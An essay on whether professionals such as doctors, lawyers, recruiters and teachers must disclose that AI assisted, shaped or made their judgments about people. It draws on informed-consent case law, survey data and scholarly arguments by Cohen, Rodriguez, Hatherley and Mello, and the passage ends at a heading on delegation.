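# When professionals must disclose that AI made or shaped their judgments

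## What people are owed by those who judge them, and how AI enters the judgment

Doctors, lawyers, recruiters and teachers judge other people, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to do it, often without those people knowing. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares two American surveys, in which 81% of doctors reported using AI in their practices and 16% of adults believed that a doctor or other provider had ever used it in their care. Law and professional ethics contain rules on what a professional must tell a patient, client, applicant or student. Legislators, courts and professional bodies wrote most of those rules before this software existed, and they are still working out how the rules apply to it.

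Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, imagines a patient waiting for MRI results. A doctor the patient trusts says there is no tumour, and so nothing to treat, and signs the report. Weeks later the patient learns that an algorithm had ruled out the cancer and that the law had not required anyone to mention it.

A client asks a lawyer whether to accept a settlement offer. The lawyer's letter recommends accepting it and includes a summary of the case law that came from a chatbot. In hiring, software ranks 400 résumés for one job, a recruiter opens the top thirty, and the other 370 applicants get a standard rejection. The Boston Globe's *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it* describes a real case from teaching. Marie, aged 22, got an A on a three-page essay for an online anthropology course at Southern New Hampshire University.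 In the comments section, her professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT that included the marking rubric and a request for some "really nice feedback" for her.

People in these positions have several reasons to want to know how the professional reached the judgment. A patient who hears about the software before the scan can ask for a radiologist's own reading or go to another hospital. After the scan, according to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a patient who knows that AI contributed is better placed to ask informed questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that nobody would otherwise notice. Such software can also perform worse on children, people with a high body-mass index and people with non-white skin when the training data contain too few of them, so some patients have a specific question to ask. Patients seeking a second opinion also need to know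 about the software, because the two opinions may not be independent if both doctors rely on it.

Disclosure can also help people find out who is responsible for an error. One focus-group member in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* saw no need to hear about AI in appointment scheduling, but did want to hear about it in device monitoring, to know "who to contact or what to do" if something went wrong. A lawyer's client has a similar interest, since AI errors do reach the courts. *ChatGPT Is Not a Lawyer* (Cheng and Marquetti, 2026) cites a database of more than 900 cases worldwide that contain them.

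### Disclosure, consent, explanation and the right to contest

Four terms are easily confused in arguments about these duties. *Disclosure*, or notice, means telling the affected person that AI has played or will play a part. It does not by itself give that person a choice. *Informed consent* is permission from someone who has the information they need to decide. An *explanation* is an account of how or why the judgment was reached. For AI systems, *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) defines explainability as providing information about a system's logic, core parameters and specific purposes. Many policy texts require this but don't specify whether the account should cover the system in general or the single decision, or whether it should come before or after the decision. The *right to contest* is the right to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. *Counterfactual Explanations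 and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives a practical test for this right, requiring that the person have enough information to support a demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision.

A patient can have disclosure, explanation, consent or a way to contest the advice without the other three. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation for bowel cancer, relying partly on a model that predicts a 12% risk of a serious complication for this patient. With disclosure alone, the admission form says that clinicians may use AI, but the patient cannot decline it, and nobody will explain the 12% or review it. With explanation alone, the surgeon goes through the patient's age, frailty and earlier abdominal surgery, which the model weighed, without mentioning a model. With consent alone, the patient hears the risks and alternatives and agrees to the operation without learning that software contributed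 to the advice. Whether that consent is informed depends on whether the software's part was material, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it significant to the decision. With contestation alone, the hospital lets every patient ask a second surgeon to review a recommendation, so this patient can challenge the advice before agreeing to anything, without having heard of the model.

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three issues that are easily confused under the phrase "consent for medical AI": consent to the treatment itself, whether AI's role is material to that consent, and the lawful processing of the patient's data. A patient who signs a form allowing a microphone in the consulting room has agreed to be recorded, but not to the use of software that suggests a diagnosis.

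In practice, the right to contest depends on the other three. According to the submissions analysed in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a person needs some explanation to judge whether there is anything to contest, then a way to reach a reviewer, and then an explanation of the new decision, which they may contest in turn. But an explanation of how a system reached its result does not show whether the result complied with the relevant rules, as *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) points out. If a recruiter tells a rejected applicant that the software marked down a two-year gap in employment, the applicant still cannot tell whether the employer was entitled to count the gap.

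*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking "recourse." People who contest a decision think it was wrong, while people who seek recourse accept it as correct and want to know how to change the outcome, for example by taking a refresher course and applying again. Asking for a person to step in is a third kind of request. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lists human intervention and the right to contest separately, and according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, asking for human intervention does not amount to asking for a different outcome.

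Proposals for reform differ mainly in how much they would require. Rodriguez would have doctors acknowledge AI once it goes from background tool to meaningful participant in a diagnosis or treatment decision, but would not require a technical explanation, a veto or a human-only route. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, goes much further, arguing that patients should learn where AI enters their care, which decisions it can influence and which stay under human control. Where feasible, they should also be able to decline it, question its recommendations and have a human review them. Yu's version is expensive because someone has to provide the alternative to AI. A radiology department could follow Rodriguez's rule for every scan, but the rule's value would then depend on what patients are free to do with the information.

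### Assisted, shaped and made

A common objection to disclosure is that AI is a tool, and professionals do not list their tools. One patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools the customer never asks about, but another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A bioinformatician in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether a surgeon should also need permission to use a type of suture. Current practice gives the objection some support. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) notes that doctors do not usually discuss some aids that affect treatment with patients, including automatic electrocardiogram readers and rule-based risk classifiers.

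Most of the public seems unpersuaded by the case against disclosure. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of American adults call it extremely or very important that a provider tells them when AI is used in their care. Even people who argue against disclosure tend to attach a condition. One respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* thought that patients need not always know if the professional is in charge and the system is "merely a tool", an argument that depends on whether that description is accurate.

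There are three degrees of AI involvement in a judgment. A judgment is AI-assisted if AI did surrounding work, such as transcription or search, but proposed no conclusion. It is AI-shaped if AI proposed a conclusion, score, ranking or draft, and a professional weighed it before deciding. It is AI-made if the AI's output took effect as the decision, or if a professional adopted the output without independent review. Independent review means that the professional examines the case personally and is really free to reject the output.

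| Tool | What it produces | Usual degree | What moves it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription tool | A word-for-word record of a consultation | Assisted | It starts to select, summarise or suggest |
| Scan flag | A mark where a tumour may be | Shaped | The radiologist signs without examining the image |
| Drafted message | A reply to a patient or client, with advice in it | Shaped | The sender forwards it unread |
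| Résumé ranking | An ordered list of applicants | Shaped | The recruiter never opens the lower part of the list |
| Automatic essay score | A mark, often with comments | Shaped, if the teacher also marks the essay | The score goes straight to the student |

The degree to which AI shapes a judgment depends on how a tool is used, so the same product can shape judgments to different degrees on the same day. For a single vacancy, the résumé ranking was one consideration among others for the thirty applicants whose résumés the recruiter read, but it was the whole decision for the other 370. Similarly, when hospital software sorts scans by urgency, a radiologist still reads every scan, but the software's ordering can determine who waits.

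Teachers' grades can be AI-made or AI-shaped. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, an engineering teacher describes building an AI assistant after returning from two days of field trips to roughly 450 ungraded assignments. One feature, which the teacher has since removed, could send students a grade and a comment before the teacher had reviewed them. Grades sent that way were AI-made. In Scientific American's *After teaching for 30 years, Jen Roberts has found an unlikely ally* (2026), Roberts uses AI as a check on tired or irritable marking. When it suggests a higher grade, Roberts looks at the work again and often agrees, which makes the grade AI-shaped. Marie's comments section does not show which kind of feedback she got, since a professor can ask a chatbot for nice feedback after reading an essay or instead of reading it.

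Other scales divide the range differently, and their labels can mislead. *CPT Appendix S*, part of the American Medical Association's codes for billing medical services, sorts software by its output into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Software that produces a risk score is augmentative. Software that recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific treatment is autonomous, at Level I, even though a doctor has to decide whether to accept or reject the recommendation. If the doctor weighs it, the judgment is AI-shaped. "Autonomous" probably matches what a patient would take it to mean only at Level III, where the software starts the treatment itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes. In 2025, Stanford Health Policy called autonomous AI rare in health care, though Yu already cites a Utah pilot programme that uses it to renew prescriptions.

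### How a transcription tool moves up the scale

The AMA's panel revised its scale in May 2026 partly because applicants and reviewers needed a clearer line between assistive and augmentative software, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and turn it into text, raise the same difficulty. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), works through a series of them to clarify which count as medical devices. A scribe that only produces a transcript is not a medical device. One that offers "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses is, whatever disclaimers the maker attaches, and so is one that files its own notes and orders follow-up tests with no clinician involved. These three kinds of scribe correspond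 closely to AI that assisted, shaped or made a judgment.

AI scribes that write summaries are the difficult case. The MHRA treats the summary like a transcript because the maker intends the tool only to save administrative work and the clinician reviews the text before it enters the record. The Royal College of Physicians objected in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that these tools determine what is important enough to include, and that a summary that informs a diagnosis is decision support "in all but name".

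The College has the better argument on the narrower question of whether the software shaped the judgment. According to *For the record*, a review covering dentistry and wider healthcare, transcription has to be faithful to what people said, whereas selecting what is clinically relevant and what to leave out "requires judgment". Suppose a patient who has come about a knee mentions some tightness in the chest. The transcript will include this, but the summary may leave it out, and the next doctor will probably read the summary. The MHRA was instead deciding which products fall under device law, which depends on the maker's intended purpose. An identical summarising scribe becomes a medical device if the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A patient therefore cannot infer from a tool's legal status how much it influenced the doctor.

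Scribes make enough mistakes for this to matter. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites one study that found at least one error in 70% of draft notes, and another in which products missed or got wrong an average of 26.3% of the key clinical elements. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report an error that was easy to catch, in which their scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. They also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft note for a patient who had described a history of cancer. If the cardiologist had signed that note without reading it, a note-taking tool would have made a treatment recommendation.

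How much a tool shapes a judgment can also change after a hospital has bought it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers functions ranging from transcripts to suggested referrals, and users who type their own instructions may unintentionally push a product beyond its intended purpose. Under NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), hospital boards are responsible for having a process to review such changes.

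Koliou and colleagues propose setting the level for a whole tool by whichever function in actual use has the most influence, a rule that works well here. In their example, a tool for patients considering bowel surgery starts as a plain-language leaflet, gains a chatbot, then passes on an individual estimate of complications, and finally ranks treatments. Each addition calls for stronger safeguards. Review by a clinician may reduce the risk but does not move the tool to a lower level. Their five-level framework still awaits independent validation, but the rule would also work with three levels. Under it, a scribe with its summary function switched on is no longer just a transcription tool.

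### Relationships people choose and relationships they cannot easily refuse

How people can act on this information depends on their relationship with whoever is judging them. Patients and clients mostly choose that relationship. They can ask about AI before they agree to anything, and a client who dislikes the answer can hire another lawyer. A job applicant who objects to the software can withdraw, but then loses the chance of the job. Students usually cannot choose who marks their essays, and leaving a required course may mean giving up the degree.

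Some patients have less choice than the forms they sign imply. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes "front-door consent", where patients must accept a clinic's terms or do without its care. In Britain, patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, it is less clear that they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse slides of their tissue, because the law has traditionally left processing samples to medical professionals. Yu adds that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. A patient in an emergency or a defendant with a court-appointed lawyer may have no more choice than a student does.

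What disclosure can achieve depends on whether people can refuse. If they can, advance notice gives them a decision to make and gives the professional a reason to use AI in ways they would accept. If they cannot, notice does not produce consent, even when an applicant ticks a box agreeing to it. It can still prompt them to ask for an explanation and give them grounds to contest the result, provided that the employer or school has someone to hear the complaint. Notice may also help applicants more as a group than individually. An applicant can learn very little about a ranking from a single rejection, but a hundred applicants who know that the same software ranked them can compare their results and take the comparison to a regulator. A patient mainly needs to hear about the AI before the judgment, while an applicant or a student also needs the reasons afterwards and the name of someone with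 the power to reopen the application or change the mark.

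## Materiality: would a reasonable patient want to know that AI was used?

In the early 1960s, American courts began to hold doctors liable for failing to explain the risks and benefits of a treatment. Whether that duty covers the use of AI depends partly on whether the medical profession or the patient sets the standard for disclosure.

### Natanson, Canterbury and Montgomery

In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), a case brought by a woman injured by radiation treatment after breast cancer surgery, the Kansas Supreme Court adopted a physician-based standard, under which a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would customarily disclose in similar circumstances. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held instead in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) that the patient's right to decide determines what the doctor must reveal. In that case, a surgeon had not warned a young man with back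 pain that his operation carried a risk of paralysis. Under the court's reasonable-patient standard, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it when deciding whether to go ahead. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020), the first detailed study of how consent law applies to medical AI, reports that American states divide roughly evenly between the two standards.

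The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. The second part goes further than *Canterbury*, whose test is objective, and it could matter for AI. A British patient who tells the surgeon "I don't want software choosing my treatment" has a better argument that the software's role was material, even if most patients would not care.

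The physician-based standard is circular for any new technology, as Cohen points out, because doctors have not yet formed a custom. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that the share of physicians using AI has more than doubled since 2023, when it was 38%. The nearly 1,700 physicians who answered the survey in January and February reported an average of 2.3 uses each, most often writing up care and summarising research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026). But these figures show how doctors use AI, while the legal standard depends on what they tell patients. Since so few adults think a provider has ever used AI in their care, the custom may well be to say nothing, in which case the physician-based standard would not require doctors to disclose AI use.

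### What a patient would have to prove

A patient who sues for lack of informed consent in the United States has to establish four things:

1. The doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that the governing standard required the doctor to disclose.
2. That risk came about.
3. The patient, or a prudent person in the patient's position, would have decided differently after hearing of it.
4. No exception, such as an emergency, excused the doctor's silence.

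Cohen's main example shows how hard it is to judge materiality when the undisclosed fact is the use of AI. A man has prostate cancer, and his doctor recommends removing the prostate instead of active surveillance (monitoring the tumour and treating it if it progresses). The doctor explains the operation at length, including the risks of incontinence and erectile dysfunction, but does not mention that the recommendation came from an AI system that had analysed the man's age, tumour size and other details in his record.

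Suppose the operation leaves him incontinent. The doctor warned him about incontinence, so he can't base his claim on that risk. He has to identify another, presumably that the software would recommend an operation he did not need, and then prove that it did. That is hard to prove because nobody can observe how he would have fared under surveillance. He also has to show that he, or a prudent person in his place, would have refused the operation if told about the software, even though a doctor he trusted endorsed the advice. If the operation cures him without complications and he later learns about the AI, he may be angry, but he has no claim of this kind, however material the fact was.

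Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, raises another difficulty in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. When doctors using AI get better results than doctors alone, it is unclear whether an injured patient would have avoided the injury without the software. Mello also finds little evidence so far of legal claims about software in general.

A patient can recover nominal damages in battery for an unauthorised operation that did no harm, and a Pennsylvania court allowed a battery claim in 1996 after a different surgeon had started the patient's operation. The man with prostate cancer could bring a battery claim only if a court accepted Cohen's analogy between AI and a substitute surgeon, which belongs to the law on delegation. Some states also limit the duty to disclose to surgery and other invasive procedures. In those states, a patient whose doctor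 relied on AI in recommending a preventive HIV drug might have no claim at all.

So even if AI involvement is material, lawsuits over failing to disclose it will be rare and mostly unsuccessful. Materiality is more likely to matter as a guide to what doctors should tell patients, and to what hospitals and legislators should require them to disclose.

### The argument for disclosure

The argument that doctors must disclose AI has two premises and a conclusion:

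- Doctors must disclose facts that are material to a patient's decision.
- Reasonable patients attach significance to the involvement of AI in the judgment.
- Therefore, doctors must disclose the involvement of AI.

American courts interpret "material facts" more narrowly than the term suggests. Most focus on the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, and the risks and benefits of each. A substantial majority of the courts that have considered the question have held that doctors need not disclose their experience or qualifications, reasoning that only facts about the procedure are material.

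Some courts have treated facts about the doctor as material. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a patient became quadriplegic after brain surgery by a surgeon with little experience of that operation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a reasonable person would have considered the surgeon's inexperience material. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), a doctor planned to develop a commercial cell line from a patient's spleen. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose research or financial interests that may affect their judgment. Both courts accepted that a fact about the doctor can be material when it makes the operation riskier or gives the doctor a motive other than the patient's health. Using AI does not necessarily do either, so supporters of disclosure need to show that it does in the case at hand, or that patients reasonably care about AI for some other reason.

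### What surveys establish about patients

Most Americans want to know. The Pew survey that Kikuchi describes asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 about six specific tasks, in addition to the general question reported earlier.

| Task done with AI | Say the provider should tell them |
|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% |
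| Ordering prescription refills | 64% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% |

The last row shows that more than half of adults want to be told when AI schedules their appointments, yet almost nobody would accept or refuse an operation because software had picked the time. Some of the demand for disclosure must therefore come from reasons unrelated to medical decisions, such as curiosity or a feeling that disclosure is polite. The 25-point gap between scheduling and diagnosis is better evidence for materiality, because it suggests that many people care more about disclosure when the AI can affect their treatment.

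An earlier survey, published in *JAMA Network Open*, also found that more than half of respondents wanted to be notified about the use of AI, according to Psychiatric News (2024). Jodyn Platt of the University of Michigan and colleagues surveyed 2,021 adults in the summer of 2023 and showed them a video about how AI is used in health care. Because participants had just watched this explanation, their answers are harder to dismiss as a reaction to an unfamiliar word.

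Patients can want to know that AI was used without wanting to refuse it. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, surveyed and interviewed members of patient advisory councils at nine hospital sites. On a five-point scale, members gave an average of 4.48 to the statement that all patients should be informed about AI in their care, but only 3.33, close to neutral, to an option to opt out. The sample was about 20 people, nearly all white and most with degrees, so the results are only suggestive. Pew's respondents were more assertive, with 63% wanting more say over AI in their care and 21% comfortable with the say they had.

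Cohen proposed a more direct test in 2020, in which people would read the same treatment recommendation with or without a mention of AI and then accept or reject it. Cohen guessed that the mention would matter a lot when the decision was important and AI was the main input or its advice was followed automatically. Although the surveys above measure something weaker, they are still relevant to the *Canterbury* standard, under which a fact must be significant to a reasonable patient's decision but need not change it. They provide little evidence on the separate question of causation, which is whether this patient, or a prudent one, would have decided differently.

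Preferences also change. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a poll for Ohio State University's medical center in which 42% of Americans were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. Cohen sees a circularity here too, because how much patients care about AI depends on how common they believe it is, which depends on whether doctors have been telling them. In Pew's survey, 46% of adults did not know whether a provider had used AI in their care. A law requiring disclosure would change the opinions that people cite to justify it, perhaps by making AI seem either ordinary or dangerous.

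### AI as one more input

Cohen's main objection to the argument for disclosure is that doctors do not list the many sources of their judgments. In recommending surgery, the prostate patient's doctor may draw on a half-remembered lecture, the habits of colleagues during training, recent journal articles and the results of the last thirty patients. No court would require the doctor to recite these, and most patients would find it odd to hear them. If AI is one more input of this kind, it is not material either, even under the reasonable-patient standard.

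The analogy works well for some uses of AI. A doctor who asks a chatbot to find trials comparing surgery with surveillance, and then reads the trials, is using AI to assist her judgment, much as she would use a library. But the system in Cohen's example took the patient's own details and recommended surgery, which a journal article can't do, so it did part of what he had come to the doctor for. The closest ordinary comparison is with a colleague's opinion, and here Cohen is much less certain. He imagines a young doctor who phones a senior mentor about a difficult case, accepts a diagnosis without quite understanding it, and passes it on to the patient without mentioning the call. Cohen is "not sure" whether the young doctor has failed the patient.

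The inputs argument may also justify withholding some details, but not complete silence. Cohen asks whether a doctor who overruled the AI should say so. Stein and colleagues think not, because patients expect their doctor to weigh conflicting evidence, and overruling software is part of that. They still think the patient should know that AI was involved. On this view, the prostate patient should hear that the hospital uses a system to compare treatments, but the doctor need not describe every disagreement with it.

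In 1989 the medical ethicist Howard Brody proposed a more demanding rule, under which doctors would in effect think aloud, explaining the basis of their recommendation in language the patient can follow. A doctor who relied on AI would have to mention it. Cohen replies that doctors routinely don't mention the colleagues and journal articles they rely on either, so much ordinary practice would violate Brody's rule. This shows how far the law is from Brody's rule but, as Cohen admits, not that the law is right.

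### The Magic 8-Ball and the need for warrant

If a doctor chose a drug by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions, that fact would plainly be material because any reasonable patient would want to know it. Some AI systems may seem comparable because neither doctors nor developers can say how they reach a result.

Cohen replies that the problem with the 8-Ball is its lack of warrant, meaning a good reason to believe that its answers are right, rather than its opacity. Doctors prescribed aspirin without being able to explain how it worked, and patients did not object, because there was good evidence that it did work. Doctors don't need to have gathered such evidence themselves. They prescribe many drugs without having read the trials, relying on approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and clearance or testing could supply the same assurance for AI.

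This suggests that doctors must disclose their reliance on AI only when there is no such assurance. The prostate patient would be told about a system that a hospital had built itself and never tested, but not about one that had performed well in trials on men like him. Cohen doubts that real patients would draw the line there. Someone who wants a human to weigh incontinence against survival may not care that the software passed a trial. Cohen also asks why regulators shouldn't require testing instead of using consent law to encourage it.

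Writing in Bioethics Today, Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London agree that a reasonable patient would want to know that a tool was unproven, but they deny that telling the patient makes its use acceptable. They argue that a doctor who has good reason to think a tool is faulty should not use it, even if the patient consents. This seems right for a tool that doctors believe is bad, but it is harder to apply when the evidence is merely incomplete.

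Cohen imagines a system that recommends breast cancer treatment from mammograms but was trained on too few African-American women, whose breast density tends to differ. It may be less accurate for them than for white women and still be better than the available alternative. Refusing to use it would then harm them, but a doctor who used it without telling them would hide an uncertainty that matters to them in particular. Cohen suggests that doctors might disclose it as they would the use of a cancer drug that has worked on a different cancer, explaining that there are reasons for hope but not yet enough data. In this case, a reasonable patient would want to know how good the evidence is for someone like her.

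### Where Cohen would expect a duty

Cohen concludes that existing American law usually does not require disclosure, but picks out several situations in which a claim would be more plausible:

- **The patient asks.** A doctor who falsely denies using AI resembles a doctor who lies about credentials, and a few states treat that as a breach of informed consent. Few patients know to ask, though, and at least one court has rejected a consent claim even from a patient who did ask about credentials and was misled.
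- **The tool is opaque.** If the doctor can't explain the recommendation and has no independent evidence that it is reliable, the 8-Ball comparison becomes more apt.
- **Its role is outsized.** The more automatically the doctor follows the system, the less it resembles a journal article.
- **Its purpose is to cut costs.** A hospital might adopt a system because it is cheaper, even if it makes care slightly worse. The patient's interest in knowing is then close to the one in *Moore*.

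Cohen would like the law to develop a narrower rule, in which disclosure matters most when the doctor lacks good grounds for trusting the recommendation, or when a hospital policy or an insurer's payment rule makes it hard to depart from. The second condition is useful because the patient could not otherwise discover that the doctor's choice was constrained. If an insurer will pay only for the treatment that the software recommended, the prostate patient needs to know that before taking his doctor's advice as an independent opinion.

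Lawyers still broadly agree with Cohen about current law. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke notes that there is little case law and that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. Koliou and colleagues review legal analyses from the United States, Britain and Germany, which suggest that existing consent law can handle AI through concepts such as material risk and reasonable alternatives. The analyses also suggest that doctors may need to say more while a tool is experimental or newly introduced.

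### Whether non-human judgment is material in itself

Rodriguez fundamentally disagrees with Cohen. In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, Rodriguez argues that a judgment's non-human source is a material fact under *Canterbury*, regardless of the judgment's accuracy. Consent law assumes that a human made the diagnosis and could, at least in principle, explain it. Courts already care who exercised judgment when a substitute surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Rodriguez concludes that patients have a right to know who, or what, exercised authority over their care.

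This avoids the dispute about warrant. If the AI system used for the prostate patient had excellent trial results, the case for telling him would be weaker under Cohen's approach. For Rodriguez, the results would make no difference, just as a patient is entitled to know that a different surgeon will operate even if the new surgeon is better.

Rodriguez's own example poses a problem for the argument, however, because *Canterbury* ties materiality to a decision about whether to accept a proposed therapy, and the patient whose MRI shows no tumour has no therapy to accept or refuse. That patient must still decide whether to rely on the result or get a second reading, but a court would have to extend the doctrine to protect that decision. Cohen observes that consent cases nearly always concern surgery or something else done to the patient, and seldom diagnosis. Most courts have also refused to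 treat a doctor's experience as material, which suggests that they will be slow to treat a radiologist's software as material.

Proof is a further problem, because radiology software can influence a radiologist's first impression of a scan, and the radiologist may not know by how much. Rodriguez's threshold, meaningful participation in the judgment, fairly closely matches AI-shaped judgment. A doctor who has to decide case by case whether the software was influential enough will sometimes be wrong, and will have an incentive to underestimate its influence. It would be easier to apply the rule to each tool than to each case. If a product is designed to mark tumours, the radiology department could tell every patient whose scan goes through it.

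Rodriguez argues that the rule follows from *Canterbury* and would also put it into practice through professional guidance, hospital governance, product labels and decision aids. These routes would not require an injured patient to prove anything, so the rule could have an effect even if courts rejected the legal argument.

### Hatherley's case against a duty

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, denies that doctors have even a moral duty to disclose. The claim covers only decision-support systems that stop learning after approval. It concerns only whether a doctor who stays silent does something wrong, so Hatherley could accept that disclosure is sometimes wise or kind.

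Hatherley argues against a version of the materiality argument by Jessica Findley and colleagues, who hold that information is probably material if hearing it would change a substantial number of patients' decisions. Hatherley repeats Cohen's inputs argument and adds three others.

Patients' preferences alone cannot determine what doctors must reveal. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but it would be clearly wrong to require doctors to disclose their sexuality. So a fact does not have to be disclosed merely because it would change patients' decisions. The *reasonable* patient standard is meant to exclude such prejudice. A doctor's sexuality has no bearing on the quality of a diagnosis, whereas an AI system's worse performance on certain patients does. Survey answers can still be evidence of what matters to patients, provided that someone asks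 whether their reasons are good.

Hatherley also argues that although researchers had found that people avoid algorithms, nobody had shown that patients avoid doctors who use them. The surveys cited by Stanford Health Policy provide some of the missing evidence, with 60% of American adults saying they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI. Patients can be uncomfortable without refusing care, so the objection still has some force against Findley and colleagues' version, which requires changed decisions, but less against the *Canterbury* wording.

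The remaining argument is that a reasonable patient would not object to AI, because aversion to algorithms that outperform humans is irrational. It would follow that she has no reason to want the information only if aversion were the sole reason to want it. A patient who is happy with AI may still want to know whether the system was tested on people her age, or may want a second opinion from a hospital that doesn't use it. And a patient can't tell whether aversion would be irrational in a particular case without knowing something about the system's performance.

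One argument for disclosure is that AI systems have values built in. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, gave priority to treatments that maximised lifespan over those most likely to preserve quality of life. In the prostate case, a system with the same priorities could recommend surgery to a man who cared more about remaining continent than about a small gain in survival. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who knows what the system favours can discuss the choice properly without mentioning the system. This is a good reply when the doctor does know. The man needs to hear that the recommendation put survival first, and he can use that information whether the recommendation came from software or a textbook. But a doctor who doesn't know what the system favours can't give him this material fact, and ought at least to say that the recommendation came from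 a system whose priorities are unclear.

Hatherley's strongest concern is that a signed disclosure form could help hospitals and developers avoid responsibility for a biased or unreliable system, which they should fix or stop using. Spector-Bagdady and London share this worry. It is a good reason not to treat disclosure as an excuse, though patients could still be told about tools that have met a proper standard.

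Hatherley thinks a right to refuse AI is too broad, since hospitals would have to run parallel systems without it. But a duty to disclose AI use does not depend on a right to refuse it. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) treats patients' claim to control the tools a clinician reasons with as weaker than their claim to control their own bodies. It still recommends that clinicians explain whether a large language model is involved, what it does, how far a human reviews its output and whether information leaves the institution.

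### Ask, tell or neither

Mello and two Stanford colleagues, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu, proposed a practical response to these arguments in *JAMA* in 2025. They accept that many patients would think differently about care guided by AI. But they also hold that telling patients about every tool is impractical and may overwhelm them or erode their trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. Their framework covers tools that a human oversees, and relies on two questions. How great is the risk of physical harm, based on how likely errors are to reach patients and how severe the harm could be? And can patients do anything useful with the information, such as opting out or changing their behaviour to protect their interests? The answers guide whether to ask patients for permission, tell them, or do neither.

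An ambient scribe usually carries a modest risk of physical harm if the doctor checks the draft. Patients who know about the scribe can decline the recording, hold back something they don't want in a transcript, or read the note afterwards and correct it. It makes sense to ask for their consent, and Mello's slides include a sample consent form for a scribe. The slides' disclosure list is short enough to cover in conversation: that the tool is in use, what it does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's part is, why the organisation thinks it improves care, how the organisation monitors it, and any choice the patient has.

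The other tool is a sepsis alert. Mello describes a hypothetical one called VitalSign, which scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it predicts at least a 25% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It sends no alert for Mr Park, who is recovering from surgery and whose readings are unusual even when he is well. By the time his nurse notices him deteriorating, he has severe sepsis, and he dies.

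The risk of harm is far greater here than with the scribe, but Mr Park can do much less about it. The alert is part of how the ward runs, and Spector-Bagdady and London point out that neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out of such systems, so asking his permission would be a formality. Under the framework, the hospital might reasonably tell him nothing at the bedside, although Mello, Char and Xu would still expect the organisation to be open about its use of AI and to involve patients in governing it.

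The result fits poorly with materiality, since a reasonable patient would surely care more about software that monitors for sepsis than about software that takes notes. Under the framework, disclosure depends on what patients can do with a fact as well as how much it matters to them. That is sensible when staff have limited time, but the answer then depends on how broadly a hospital interprets "agency". Mr Park could not have switched the system off, but his family might have been sitting beside him for hours. If a nurse had told them that software was monitoring him for sepsis and could miss it in someone with his medical history, they would have had a reason to call for help when he started to look worse.

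## Delegation: is using AI like handing the work to an unlicensed assistant?

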